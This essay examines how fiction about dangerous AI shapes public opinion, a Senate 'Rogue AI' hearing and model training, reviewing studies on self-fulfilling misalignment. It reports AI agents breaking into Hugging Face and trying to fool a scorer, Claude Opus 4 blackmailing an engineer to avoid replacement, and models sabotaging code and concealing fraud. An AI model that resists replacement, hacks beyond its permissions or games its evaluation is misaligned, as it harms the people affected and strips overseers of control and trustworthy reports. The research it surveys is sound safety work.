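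Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on 30 September. Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) do not report any senator or witness mentioning a film. Someone may have mentioned one without it being reported, though reporters tend to include remarks like a Terminator joke. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, called the recent incidents "our warning shots".

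Scenario fiction reached the hearing more directly through one of the witnesses, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*. He told senators that companies might put "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", which is roughly the scenario's plot. He presented this as a forecast and recommended specific disclosures, including incident logs and the share of computing power that companies use for safety research.

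Hawley was unsure about extinction but concerned about hacking. He called the agents "a product" and said the makers of a reckless product should pay for the damage. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said criminal law would be hard to apply because hacking statutes usually require proof that a person intended the offence. Congress wrote its computer crime laws of the 1980s for intruders like the teenager in *WarGames*, but the July 2026 break-in may have had no human intruder.

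A lawsuit filed in a California court on 29 September, the day before the hearing, raised the same question of responsibility. Liu reports that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack broke the state's computer-access law. The group did not seek damages but asked for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the break-in was serious.

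### Did the film bring the event attention?

The phrase "Skynet Day" can't explain the first wave of attention, which began five days before the Associated Press published the phrase. But readers' familiarity with the film could have had an effect without it. The two disclosures allow a rough comparison, since both concerned the same break-in by AI agents but only the second drew a large audience. The second revealed that a company's own machines had escaped its control, which readers already knew as the plot of the film.

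The disclosures also differed in other ways, however. OpenAI is far better known than Hugging Face, and a company's admission that it had unknowingly hacked another would have been news even without *The Terminator*. Some of the coverage did not rely on the film. Axios, for example, presented the attack as a cybersecurity warning that experts had expected for years.

The film seems to have had even less influence in Congress. Hawley opened his investigation two days after Coxon's post and more than six weeks after the Skynet story. Congress's usual August recess accounts for some of the delay, but the order of events suggests that senators responded more to warnings from people inside the companies than to a comparison with a film.

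### Did it make the event easier to dismiss or misread?

Trump's image of marching robots is the best evidence that film imagery helped someone dismiss the danger. An army of robots is easier to ridicule than a report on 1,200 agents that tried to fool a scorer. But he also cited competition with China and his belief that his opponents invent hoaxes, and he would very probably have rejected the warnings even without that image. Other people doubted the event for reasons unrelated to fiction. By 23 July, *The first known runaway AI agent* (Willison, 2026) had linked to a commentary whose title raised the possibility that the event was "a very bad marketing stunt".

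The evidence of misreading is firmer, though the film is only one possible cause. The OECD entry described many agents as one system, as a reader thinking of Skynet might. But early reports also described a single agent or model, and the number of agents surprised even one of the investigators, who writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* of having thought that the activity might have come from one initial agent, or from a test designed for several. The word "Day" also misleads by suggesting a single moment, like the one when Skynet wakes up. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before Hugging Face.

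Comparisons with the film could also shift blame from the company to the machine. In *OpenAI's Hacking Story Got Worse, Plus Iran In US Water Systems*, Fisher (2026) objected to this early on, describing the attacks as "Less Terminator, more big-tech negligence". Hawley investigated the company, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, according to Tuquero, so at least those officials did not shift blame away from it.

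A survey experiment could test both claims by giving people the same account of the break-in with and without the word "Skynet". Carpenter's 2013 experiment with the label "killer robots" suggests that the average effect on opinion would be small. The survey experiment wouldn't show whether the word made people more likely to read the account.

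## Stories about AI as training data for AI

Stories about Skynet reach AI systems as well as people, because developers train language models on text that includes novels, film summaries and fan fiction. Some researchers suspect that this gives fiction a second way to affect AI risk. Besides leading a senator to worry about rogue machines, a film might inspire thousands of web pages that make an AI system trained on them slightly more likely to behave like the machine in the film. The stories could contribute to harm in this way even if no human reader believed them.

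### From text to conduct

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. To continue a detective story well, it has to learn what detectives in stories tend to do. In the same way, it learns what AIs tend to do from stories about HAL and later fictional AIs, as well as from news reports and research papers.

Developers then post-train the model, rewarding the answers they want until it behaves like a helpful assistant. But they can't cover every situation, and when a prompt describes one unlike the post-training examples, the model may revert to behaving the way AIs typically do in its pretraining data.

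Suppose that an AI fights back in 70 percent of the pretraining passages where someone threatens to switch it off, while the assistant that developers have trained would do so 2 percent of the time. If a model follows its assistant training with weight w and the old passages with the remaining weight, then

P(fights back) = w × 0.02 + (1 − w) × 0.70.

In an ordinary chat, w might be 0.95, which gives about 5 percent. In an unfamiliar setting that resembles the opening of a thriller, w might be 0.5, which gives 36 percent. Real models don't contain two separate characters with fixed weights, but the formula shows two kinds of remedy. Developers can extend post-training to more situations, which raises w, or change what the model expects of AIs in general, which lowers the 0.70.

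A model can also learn a behaviour from a description alone. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When told in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German. Statements that advanced AIs deceive their makers could in principle teach a model to deceive its own makers in the same way.

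Researchers fear that text predicting misaligned AI could help to produce it, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner, who studies the subject at Google DeepMind, told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. Two studies published in 2026 have since provided stronger evidence for it.

### Models trained on different text

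In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared language models with the same design but different training text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (chunks of text that are usually a little shorter than a word).

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with nearly everything about AI removed. They trained the rest on the ordinary text plus documents that other AI models had written about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one set of these documents and well in the other. Some documents looked like research papers or news articles, and others like science fiction or film plots.

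The researchers then tested the models on 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. One question comes from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 plans its successor. The model has to choose between a successor that shares its developers' goals and one that secretly serves the model's own. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether any effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

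| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, new questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good examples added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

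Random choice would pick the misaligned action half the time. The model trained on ordinary text picked it 45 percent of the time, which is only a slight preference for behaving well, and the model trained with extra bad examples picked it 51 percent of the time, which shows no such preference. That six-point rise is the weakest result in the study. The researchers trained one model of each kind, so they can't tell how much identically trained models would differ by chance, and the rise did not appear on the new questions. The fall to 9 percent is six times as large, and it carried over to the new questions.

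Bad examples had a much stronger effect when the researchers saved them for a final billion tokens of training, where they made up half the text. This is good evidence that text about AI can shift a model's behaviour. But web pages about the Terminator are scattered through the training text rather than concentrated at the end, which is closer to the condition with the weak effect.

### Adding good examples and removing bad ones

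Removing text about AI helped less than adding examples of AI behaving well. A model that has seen almost nothing about AIs in dangerous situations has few bad examples to copy, but it also hasn't learned what a good AI would do in those situations. Many of the added documents showed this by describing an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it.

Adding good examples is also more practical than removing harmful text. A developer who relies on removal has to find nearly all the harmful text, whereas the good examples came to about 1 percent of the total. Removing harmful text as well lowered the rate only a little further, from 9 to 4 percent before post-training. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the good examples, because the researchers wrote them for the covered questions and removed harmful text with a crude keyword filter. But the good examples also worked better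 on the new questions, where the rate was 6 percent, compared with 22 percent for removal.

Post-training reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. The model with good examples throughout still chose the misaligned action much less often than the ordinary model did. Surprisingly, so did the model with bad examples throughout. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. A model ended up worse than the ordinary one only when the bad examples were added late.

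It is unknown whether such effects would survive the much longer post-training of a commercial model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on about 3,000 documents meant to make it more compassionate towards animals. It scored 77 percent on their test, against 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples about unrelated subjects. They used roughly a thousandth as much text as Tice and colleagues added throughout training, which may be why the effect wore off so quickly.

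Good examples didn't protect models from the effects of later harmful training. When Tice and colleagues trained their models further on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one that had started out best. The good examples also lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. The main test was multiple choice, so it measured which answers small models picked, not how a capable agent acts over several days.

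### How much of this is fiction?

The study examines "AI discourse", which includes news and safety research as well as stories. Its filter removed any document that named one of 32 fictional machines, such as Skynet. It also removed any document that contained one of 151 general AI terms, or that mentioned a robot or an AI alongside words like "dangerous". Technical terms such as "machine learning" triggered the filter most often, and one page it removed was a report on a public meeting about military ethics. The gap between 45 and 31 percent is therefore the effect of nearly everything people write about AI, and nobody has measured fiction's share of it.

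Tice and colleagues separately tested fiction about well-behaved AI. They added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of Huckleberry Finn with a loyal AI companion. These stories did much worse than the documents about specific dilemmas. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, so a small model may learn little from it about whether to resist being switched off. If the same holds for fiction about dangerous AI, a novel about a murderous robot may do less harm than an essay of the same length explaining why an AI would deceive its developers.

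The clearest case in a commercial model involves Claude 4. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported that during training the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published experiments, probably because its training data included transcripts of those experiments. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's test, first described in 2025, gave a model access to a fictional company's emails. *Agentic Misalignment* and the Claude 4 report quoted by Willison explain that the emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair, up to 96 percent of the time in some versions of the test, and models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers had built the scenario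 to leave few alternatives, and wrote that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this conduct. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident. Training for other skills, such as coding, might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats, but in the test the model was acting by itself with access to email.

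Two results support this. When the researchers ran a smaller version of the usual post-training, misaligned behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, so post-training didn't seem to be the cause. Changing the model's predictions about how AIs behave, with no other change to its training, reduced misaligned behaviour.

The researchers also tried changing the AI's name, in a related test about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used a name chosen at random. That fits the idea that safety training had attached good conduct to one character, and that other AIs in a story got older habits. (IFLScience describes this as a finding about blackmail, but the published result is for the sabotage test.)

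None of these results shows which texts taught the model its expectations. Kutasov and colleagues write that it "most likely" learned them through science fiction, but they didn't test this by training a version of Claude without science fiction. Blackmail over an affair is a stock plot in stories about people, so the model could have learned it from ordinary thrillers. It could also have arrived at blackmail by reasoning from its goal. In one transcript, the model had been instructed to serve American interests and reasoned that it couldn't do so if it were decommissioned. This is Omohundro's argument about self-preservation, which doesn't require a model to have seen any stories about robots.

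### What reduced the blackmail

Training the model on examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas worked poorly as a remedy until the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well.

| Training added | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI resists similar temptations | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | Average of three tests | 22% | 3% |
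| AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | Average of three tests | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents on Claude's values, plus stories of good AIs | Blackmail test | 65% | 19% |

The advice examples are the most impressive because they least resemble the test. In them, the user faces the dilemma, and the AI only has to give a thoughtful answer. They also achieved a result similar to the direct approach's with about 3 million tokens of text instead of 85 million.

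A model wrote the stories, which were openly fictional, to show an AI acting in line with Claude's constitution, the document setting out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user, and they weren't about blackmail. The narration explained the AI's reasons and showed it calmly handling self-criticism or setting boundaries. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents cut misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

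Anthropic therefore had more success with fiction than Tice and colleagues did. Its models were larger, and its stories devoted more space to the AI's reasoning than a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn* would. Kutasov and colleagues don't know what made the difference, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. The result is also weak evidence about the original cause, because a remedy can work even if its absence didn't cause the problem.

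Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like it. Sonnet 4.5 had the same training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.

Another problem is that models may learn about the blackmail test during training. The models used in the experiments couldn't have learned about it from the web, because they finished pretraining before Anthropic published it. Later models could have, and a model trained on hundreds of articles about the test may recognise it and behave accordingly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used new simulations and still found leading models sabotaging code and helping to conceal fraud.

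### What the headlines said

Anthropic stated its conclusion more strongly on X than the technical article did. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the post, in which the company said it believed the blackmail could be traced back to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description could cover safety research and news as well as novels.

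The press mostly focused on the novels and films. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), mentions only fiction. TechCrunch's headline, which Slashdot repeated in *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, omitted the company's "we believe". The Next Web (2026) wrote that "Claude did what the stories said it would do".

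Reporters had also exaggerated a film's part in Biden's executive order, but here the company supplied much of the exaggeration. The technical article mainly attributes the fault to a gap in Anthropic's own safety training, and Anthropic chose the text it trained on, although tracing the fault to other people's writing could look convenient for a developer.

### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

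The case for restraint is strongest for safety researchers. A transcript of a named model deceiving its makers gives later versions of that model a specific character to imitate, as Claude 4 seems to have done. Papers on how to monitor AIs could also teach a model how to avoid being caught. Alek Westover of Redwood Research told Transformer that a model not trained on such papers would have to work out for itself how to get around security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice.

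AI Futures Project had heard this complaint about its own scenario, *AI 2027*. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, was written before either of the 2026 studies and argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which documents saying that Claude cheats on its tasks made Claude cheat more, until fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect. It also calls anything the group writes "a drop in the ocean", and argues that if a superintelligence's behaviour depends on stray details of its pretraining text, its developers have already failed.

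They had an interest in that conclusion, and *Alignment Pretraining* weakens the first argument, since good examples still made a large difference after post-training. But it supports the second. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, so the bad examples that the researchers added throughout training were as long as roughly 42,000 novels. Those examples raised misaligned choices by six points on some questions and by none on others, and after post-training the model did better than the ordinary one. A very famous story makes up more of the training data than most, because thousands of other pages retell it, but its author can't withdraw those pages.

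Publishing less about AI threats would also have drawbacks. *AI 2027* reached a vice president, and the deceptive transcripts that affected Claude 4 came from research that other scientists needed to check. On the present evidence, novelists have no good reason to change their plots. Safety researchers do have a modest reason to keep raw transcripts and details of monitoring methods away from the programs that collect training text, while still publishing their findings.

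### Choosing the training text

Developers decide what their models train on, so they can act without asking anyone to write differently. They can filter out accounts of misaligned AI, although according to Transformer this works only if they catch roughly 90 percent of them. Or they can keep the accounts but label them as bad examples, hoping the model learns to recognise similar ones without a label. Adding examples of AI behaving well is the option with the best evidence so far.

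*Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) argues for the last of these. Finn compares current training to telling toddlers about every bad decision in history, with only an occasional uplifting tale. He is right that removing bad examples isn't enough, but the two studies suggest that stories need to be more than cheerful. The most effective texts showed an AI in a hard situation and explained why it chose as it did.

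Someone also has to decide what counts as a good AI, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the same technique could instil the values of whoever controls the training. Developers cannot always tell which texts are harmful by reading them, either. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans discusses a model trained on innocuous facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite soup and favourite composer. A filter for stories about dangerous AI would not have removed these facts, but after training on them the model began identifying as Hitler.

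## Which AI threats fiction brings forward and which it leaves out

People mostly get the AI stories that studios expect to sell, and these cover a narrow range. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge surveyed 300 works on intelligent machines, some of them nonfiction. Their paper, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, sorts the contents into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

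| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: nobody needs human workers |
| Gratification: machines fulfil people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns on its owners |

Each hope depends on people staying in control. For example, a general with a robot army has what he hoped for only while the robots obey him. The categories don't measure how often each fear comes up, but none is specifically for biased software or failing infrastructure.

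### The stories that recur

In 2017 and 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and a Cambridge research centre held four workshops with more than 150 academics, journalists, artists and officials. The resulting report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, found that the best-known English-language stories focus on machines with humanlike bodies and on extreme outcomes, either wonderful or terrible. One workshop speaker had analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, came up repeatedly in films about AI.

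How films are made largely explains which AI threats they show. An actor can play a robot more easily than a credit-scoring program. Plots need conflict, so a world in which AI works well makes a dull film. Investors also prefer films that resemble earlier successes, which helps explain the long run of *Terminator* sequels.

Many of these stories also have a lone inventor, such as Victor Frankenstein or the reclusive founder in *Ex Machina*, whereas large companies build today's leading models. People used to such stories may look for an arrogant individual and overlook the risks of deadline pressure within a large company.

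Writers have imagined plenty of exceptions. The Royal Society mentions E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which people worship the vast system that keeps them alive, until it breaks down, and Iain M. Banks's novels, in which benevolent AIs govern a society. Few people who don't read science fiction would recognise a reference to either in a headline.

The press may use pictures of robots less than its critics think. According to the Royal Society, many British news outlets illustrated articles on AI safety with the Terminator. But *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, a study of 818 images from six German print media in 2019 and 2022–23, found more pictures of people than of robots. The German images accompanied all kinds of articles about AI, so editors in both countries may still use pictures of robots when the subject is danger.

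### Dangers that rarely get a famous film

In the summer of 2020, interviewers asked 25 scholars who study AI and its future which stories about AI were missing. The scholars named *The Terminator* more than any other film as an example of the stories people already hear. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI in factories, on farms and in postal sorting, and about the people the technology affects but nobody consults.

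Their sense of what was realistic now looks outdated, though. Several dismissed human-level AI as a subject for novelists, and one said it was nonsense to think machines could substitute for people, because machines weren't flexible. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. A list of neglected but realistic dangers therefore needs revising as the technology changes, and may come to include some that once looked like fantasy.

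The Royal Society's list of overshadowed problems included biased or inaccurate decisions, loss of privacy and the fragility of digital infrastructure. The table lists four threat models that popular stories about AI seldom cover.

| Threat | How the harm comes about | Why it is hard to film | A story that comes close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | A program makes more mistakes about one group than another | No single case reveals the bias | *Gattaca*, with genes in place of software |
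| Concentrated power | A few people use obedient machines to do without everyone else's cooperation | The machine never misbehaves | *Elysium* |
| Gradual dependence | People hand over tasks until they can't take them back | Nothing happens on any particular day | "The Machine Stops", *WALL-E* |
| Failures across many systems | Many organisations rely on one model, which fails for all of them at once | The fault may have no villain behind it | The 2003 *Battlestar Galactica*, though an enemy causes the failure |

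Bias is especially hard to turn into a story because it may be visible only when two groups are compared. Suppose a bank's program wrongly refuses 8 percent of creditworthy applicants from one group and 12 percent from another. If 100,000 creditworthy people from each group apply, the second group suffers 4,000 more wrongful refusals. But a refused applicant from that group can't tell whether she is one of the extra 4,000 or one of the 8,000 whom the program would have refused at the lower rate.

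Failures across many systems are also easier to see in numbers. If 1,000 hospitals each use their own scheduling program, and each program has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, about ten hospitals will have trouble each day and their neighbours can take the overflow. If they all use the same program and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still ten failures a day, but nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day no hospital can help another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a small number of models, so they had this kind of shared weakness.

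These slower dangers could still end in catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence (as in *The Terminator*), from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken a society until some shock brings it down. A society that could no longer run its hospitals and banks without AI would face an accumulative risk, which fits neither category when critics classify every danger as science fiction or present harm.

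### What viewers think of AI

Few Americans in a March 2020 survey thought first of an uprising when asked about AI, which suggests that films had not taught most of them to fear one. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports what first came to mind for the 1,936 adults surveyed. Only 35 people, fewer than 2 percent, named the Terminator or Skynet, and about 11 percent mentioned any science fiction at all. The end of the world or a machine takeover came up in 56 answers, compared with 39 about surveillance and 38 about job losses. Far more people, 554 or 29 percent, gave an answer that involved robots, so respondents associated AI with a physical machine much more often than with an enemy.

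Most answers were a word or a short phrase, so respondents could easily have left out a film they half remembered. The survey also took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

People who watched a lot of science fiction were neither more nor less supportive of AI than other people. When Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of the same people again that autumn, the amount of science fiction they watched didn't predict any change in support either. The measure of support combined three questions, about developing AI, public funding for research and banning AI altogether. The researchers suggest that the effects of menacing and friendly machines may cancel out. They point out, citing work by Karim Nader and others, that Hollywood has also portrayed helpful AIs, such as Data in *Star Trek*.

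Watching science fiction mattered in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted support in the autumn, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.89 for frequent viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for those who hardly watched it. But among frequent viewers, it was 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends and family and 2.65 for those who didn't.

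Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which mostly favoured AI in 2020, made the friendly machines more believable, while conversations dwelt on the frightening ones because they were more fun to talk about. That is plausible, but the survey didn't record what people discussed. All the combinations together explained less than 1 percent of the differences in support.

Other surveys have found that viewers are more favourable towards AI and robots. *The Future of Farming* (Bingaman and Tellesen, 2025) found that Californians who watched a lot of science fiction tended to support AI in agriculture. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, a preliminary study of visitors to a London film event, found that people who had seen more robot films felt more positive about robots. Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots* describes a study in which older adults who could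 recall more film robots were less anxious about using one. Enthusiasm for technology could explain all three results, as it could for gene editing. Viewers' attitudes also seem to depend on what the machine is for, since devoted fans of science fiction were more likely than other people to oppose autonomous weapons.

### What happens when researchers choose the story

The March 2020 survey also included an experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021). It randomly assigned people to one of 16 groups, one for each combination of four text options and four picture options. One text promised that AI could make people safer and solve many problems, and another warned that it "could spell the end of humanity". Some people saw one of these texts, some saw both and some saw neither. The pictures showed voice assistants, friendly household robots,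 or the Skynet logo with a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. The remaining groups saw no pictures.

The frightening pictures had no significant effect by themselves. The texts had a small but significant effect. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful text and 2.41 after the warning, though neither group differed significantly from people who read no text. The largest gap was between people who got the hopeful text with the voice assistants (2.70) and people who got the warning with the film villains (2.22).

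That half-point gap probably overstates the effect. With about 120 people in each group, the highest and lowest of 16 averages would typically differ by about 0.3 by chance. But the extremes fell where we would expect them if matching words and pictures mattered, and the overall interaction was statistically significant. A picture of the Terminator may therefore add force to an article mainly when the article already predicts disaster.

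A story can also make a robot seem less strange. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), 75 people met the Telenoid, a robot that looks unsettlingly human. Those who had read a short story beforehand found it less eerie. With about 25 people in each of three groups, the study was likely to detect only a large effect, so it would be worth repeating with more people.

Psychologists have found something similar with a full-length film. People randomly assigned to watch a film with a humanoid robot in a leading role understood such robots better afterwards than people assigned a different film. Those who understood the robots better found it easier to relate them to their own lives, and people who did so tended to be more open to the robots. Only the gain in understanding can be attributed to the film, because the other links are correlations. Neither experiment measured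 how dangerous people thought AI was, and someone who feels comfortable beside a robot can still worry about who controls its software.

### Imagining a future and expecting it

Most surveys ask what people think will happen, which misses any effect fiction has on what they can picture. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None was studying science or engineering. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

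The 60 students easily came up with bad futures, often from films. Fifty of them brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 liked it. About a third used a title as shorthand, and one described a terrible future as being like *The Matrix*. Eight said that science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of those had already mentioned some. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

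Students described good futures in much less detail than bad ones. They hoped for better healthcare or for robots that would wash the dishes, and few could describe a society organised differently from their own. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of detailed positive stories.

Hardly any of the students expected the films to come true. Two thought science fiction highly realistic, six thought it entirely unrealistic, and most of the rest thought it contained some truth, which the film-makers had exaggerated. They tended to place the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few reacted against the gloom and became more optimistic. These responses support Yudkowsky's observation that people can keep a film in mind without believing it.

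By 2024–25 the students had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they relied less on films. They talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions, which suggests that using a technology can fill in some of what films leave out. For some students, though, the programs made the films' plots more believable.

The interviews can't establish that films caused the gap. Happiness may just be harder to describe than disaster, for novelists and students alike. It would help to compare answers about a subject with few famous disaster films, such as the future of farming. If people also describe a ruined countryside in much more detail than a thriving one, the shortage of hopeful AI stories isn't the main cause.

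Vicsek and Pinter also worry that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film, or put off dealing with it because films have led them to expect it only in the distant future. People who think a danger is that far off have little reason to ask for laws now.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the line as typical of critics who think existential risk gets too much attention. The complaint depends on people's concern being limited, so that worrying about extinction leaves less of it for biased software.

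Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

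The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, as intended, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also drew concern away from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Change after catastrophe headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Yes |
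| AI's capacity to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capacity to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would probably pass the usual significance test by chance.

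Only one of the seven changes is a decrease. It is large enough to take seriously, but it didn't appear again in the third study. The published figures for that study imply that the true effect on impact is between roughly −0.2 and +0.4, which rules out a decrease as large as the earlier one but not a small one. In every group, people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophic ones.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms. They are only indirect evidence about fiction, because the participants read news, not stories. A two-hour film might absorb viewers more than five headlines can. The experiments also didn't include officials, who have to divide budgets and time as well as their concern.

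*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes a similar distinction. According to the review, the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted is still an open question. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

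*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) expresses more confidence that talk of extinction has not distracted from present harms. It finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, even for policy, because attention to present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased.

Both sides could be right. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI one year, nine about present harms and one about catastrophe. The next year it holds twenty, fourteen about present harms and six about catastrophe. Present harms get five more hearings, but their share falls from 90 to 70 percent. Whether the six hearings on catastrophe took time from present harms depends on what the committee would otherwise have done with it. If fear of catastrophe persuaded its members to take up AI at all, present harms received more attention than they would have without it.

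A label from fiction can make one of two risks sound foolish in an otherwise fair comparison. When Hoes announced the results, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, accepted the finding but called that phrase "totally inappropriate".

Campaigners have a more practical reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. The paper argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation. Jacob Coxon's warning of extinction did stir Congress less than a year later, but Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have mattered more than the wording. After only a few months, it is too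 early to tell whether the mobilisation will last.

### Harm or help

The Future of Life Institute, which helped make *Slaughterbots*, has long complained that pictures of the Terminator mislead people about AI risk. A dangerous AI could do a lot of damage with only an internet connection, and it could be as indifferent to people as the paperclip maximiser.

Defenders of the film answer that its core worry is sound, because even without metal skeletons, an army could hand its weapons to a machine and fail to take back control in time. The film is misleading about how and why an AI would attack people, but fairly good on why switching it off might come too late. Viewers could learn either lesson, but most people remember the metal skeleton rather than the loss of control.

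According to one legal argument, decades of films about murderous machines have turned audiences against AI, and this hostility makes politicians more willing to pause development or create an agency to license advanced systems. Licensing could slow innovation, and a pause might be hard to lift because people tend to prefer the status quo.

The argument's first step is weak. Brewer and colleagues found no overall link between watching science fiction and support for AI, even though one of their questions was about an outright ban. Film imagery also gives opponents of regulation something to ridicule, as when President Trump joked about marching robots. A bad reason for holding a view doesn't make the view wrong. Governments license pilots and new medicines because of crashes and poisonings. A case for licensing AI needs comparable evidence, whatever first drew a senator's attention to the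 idea.

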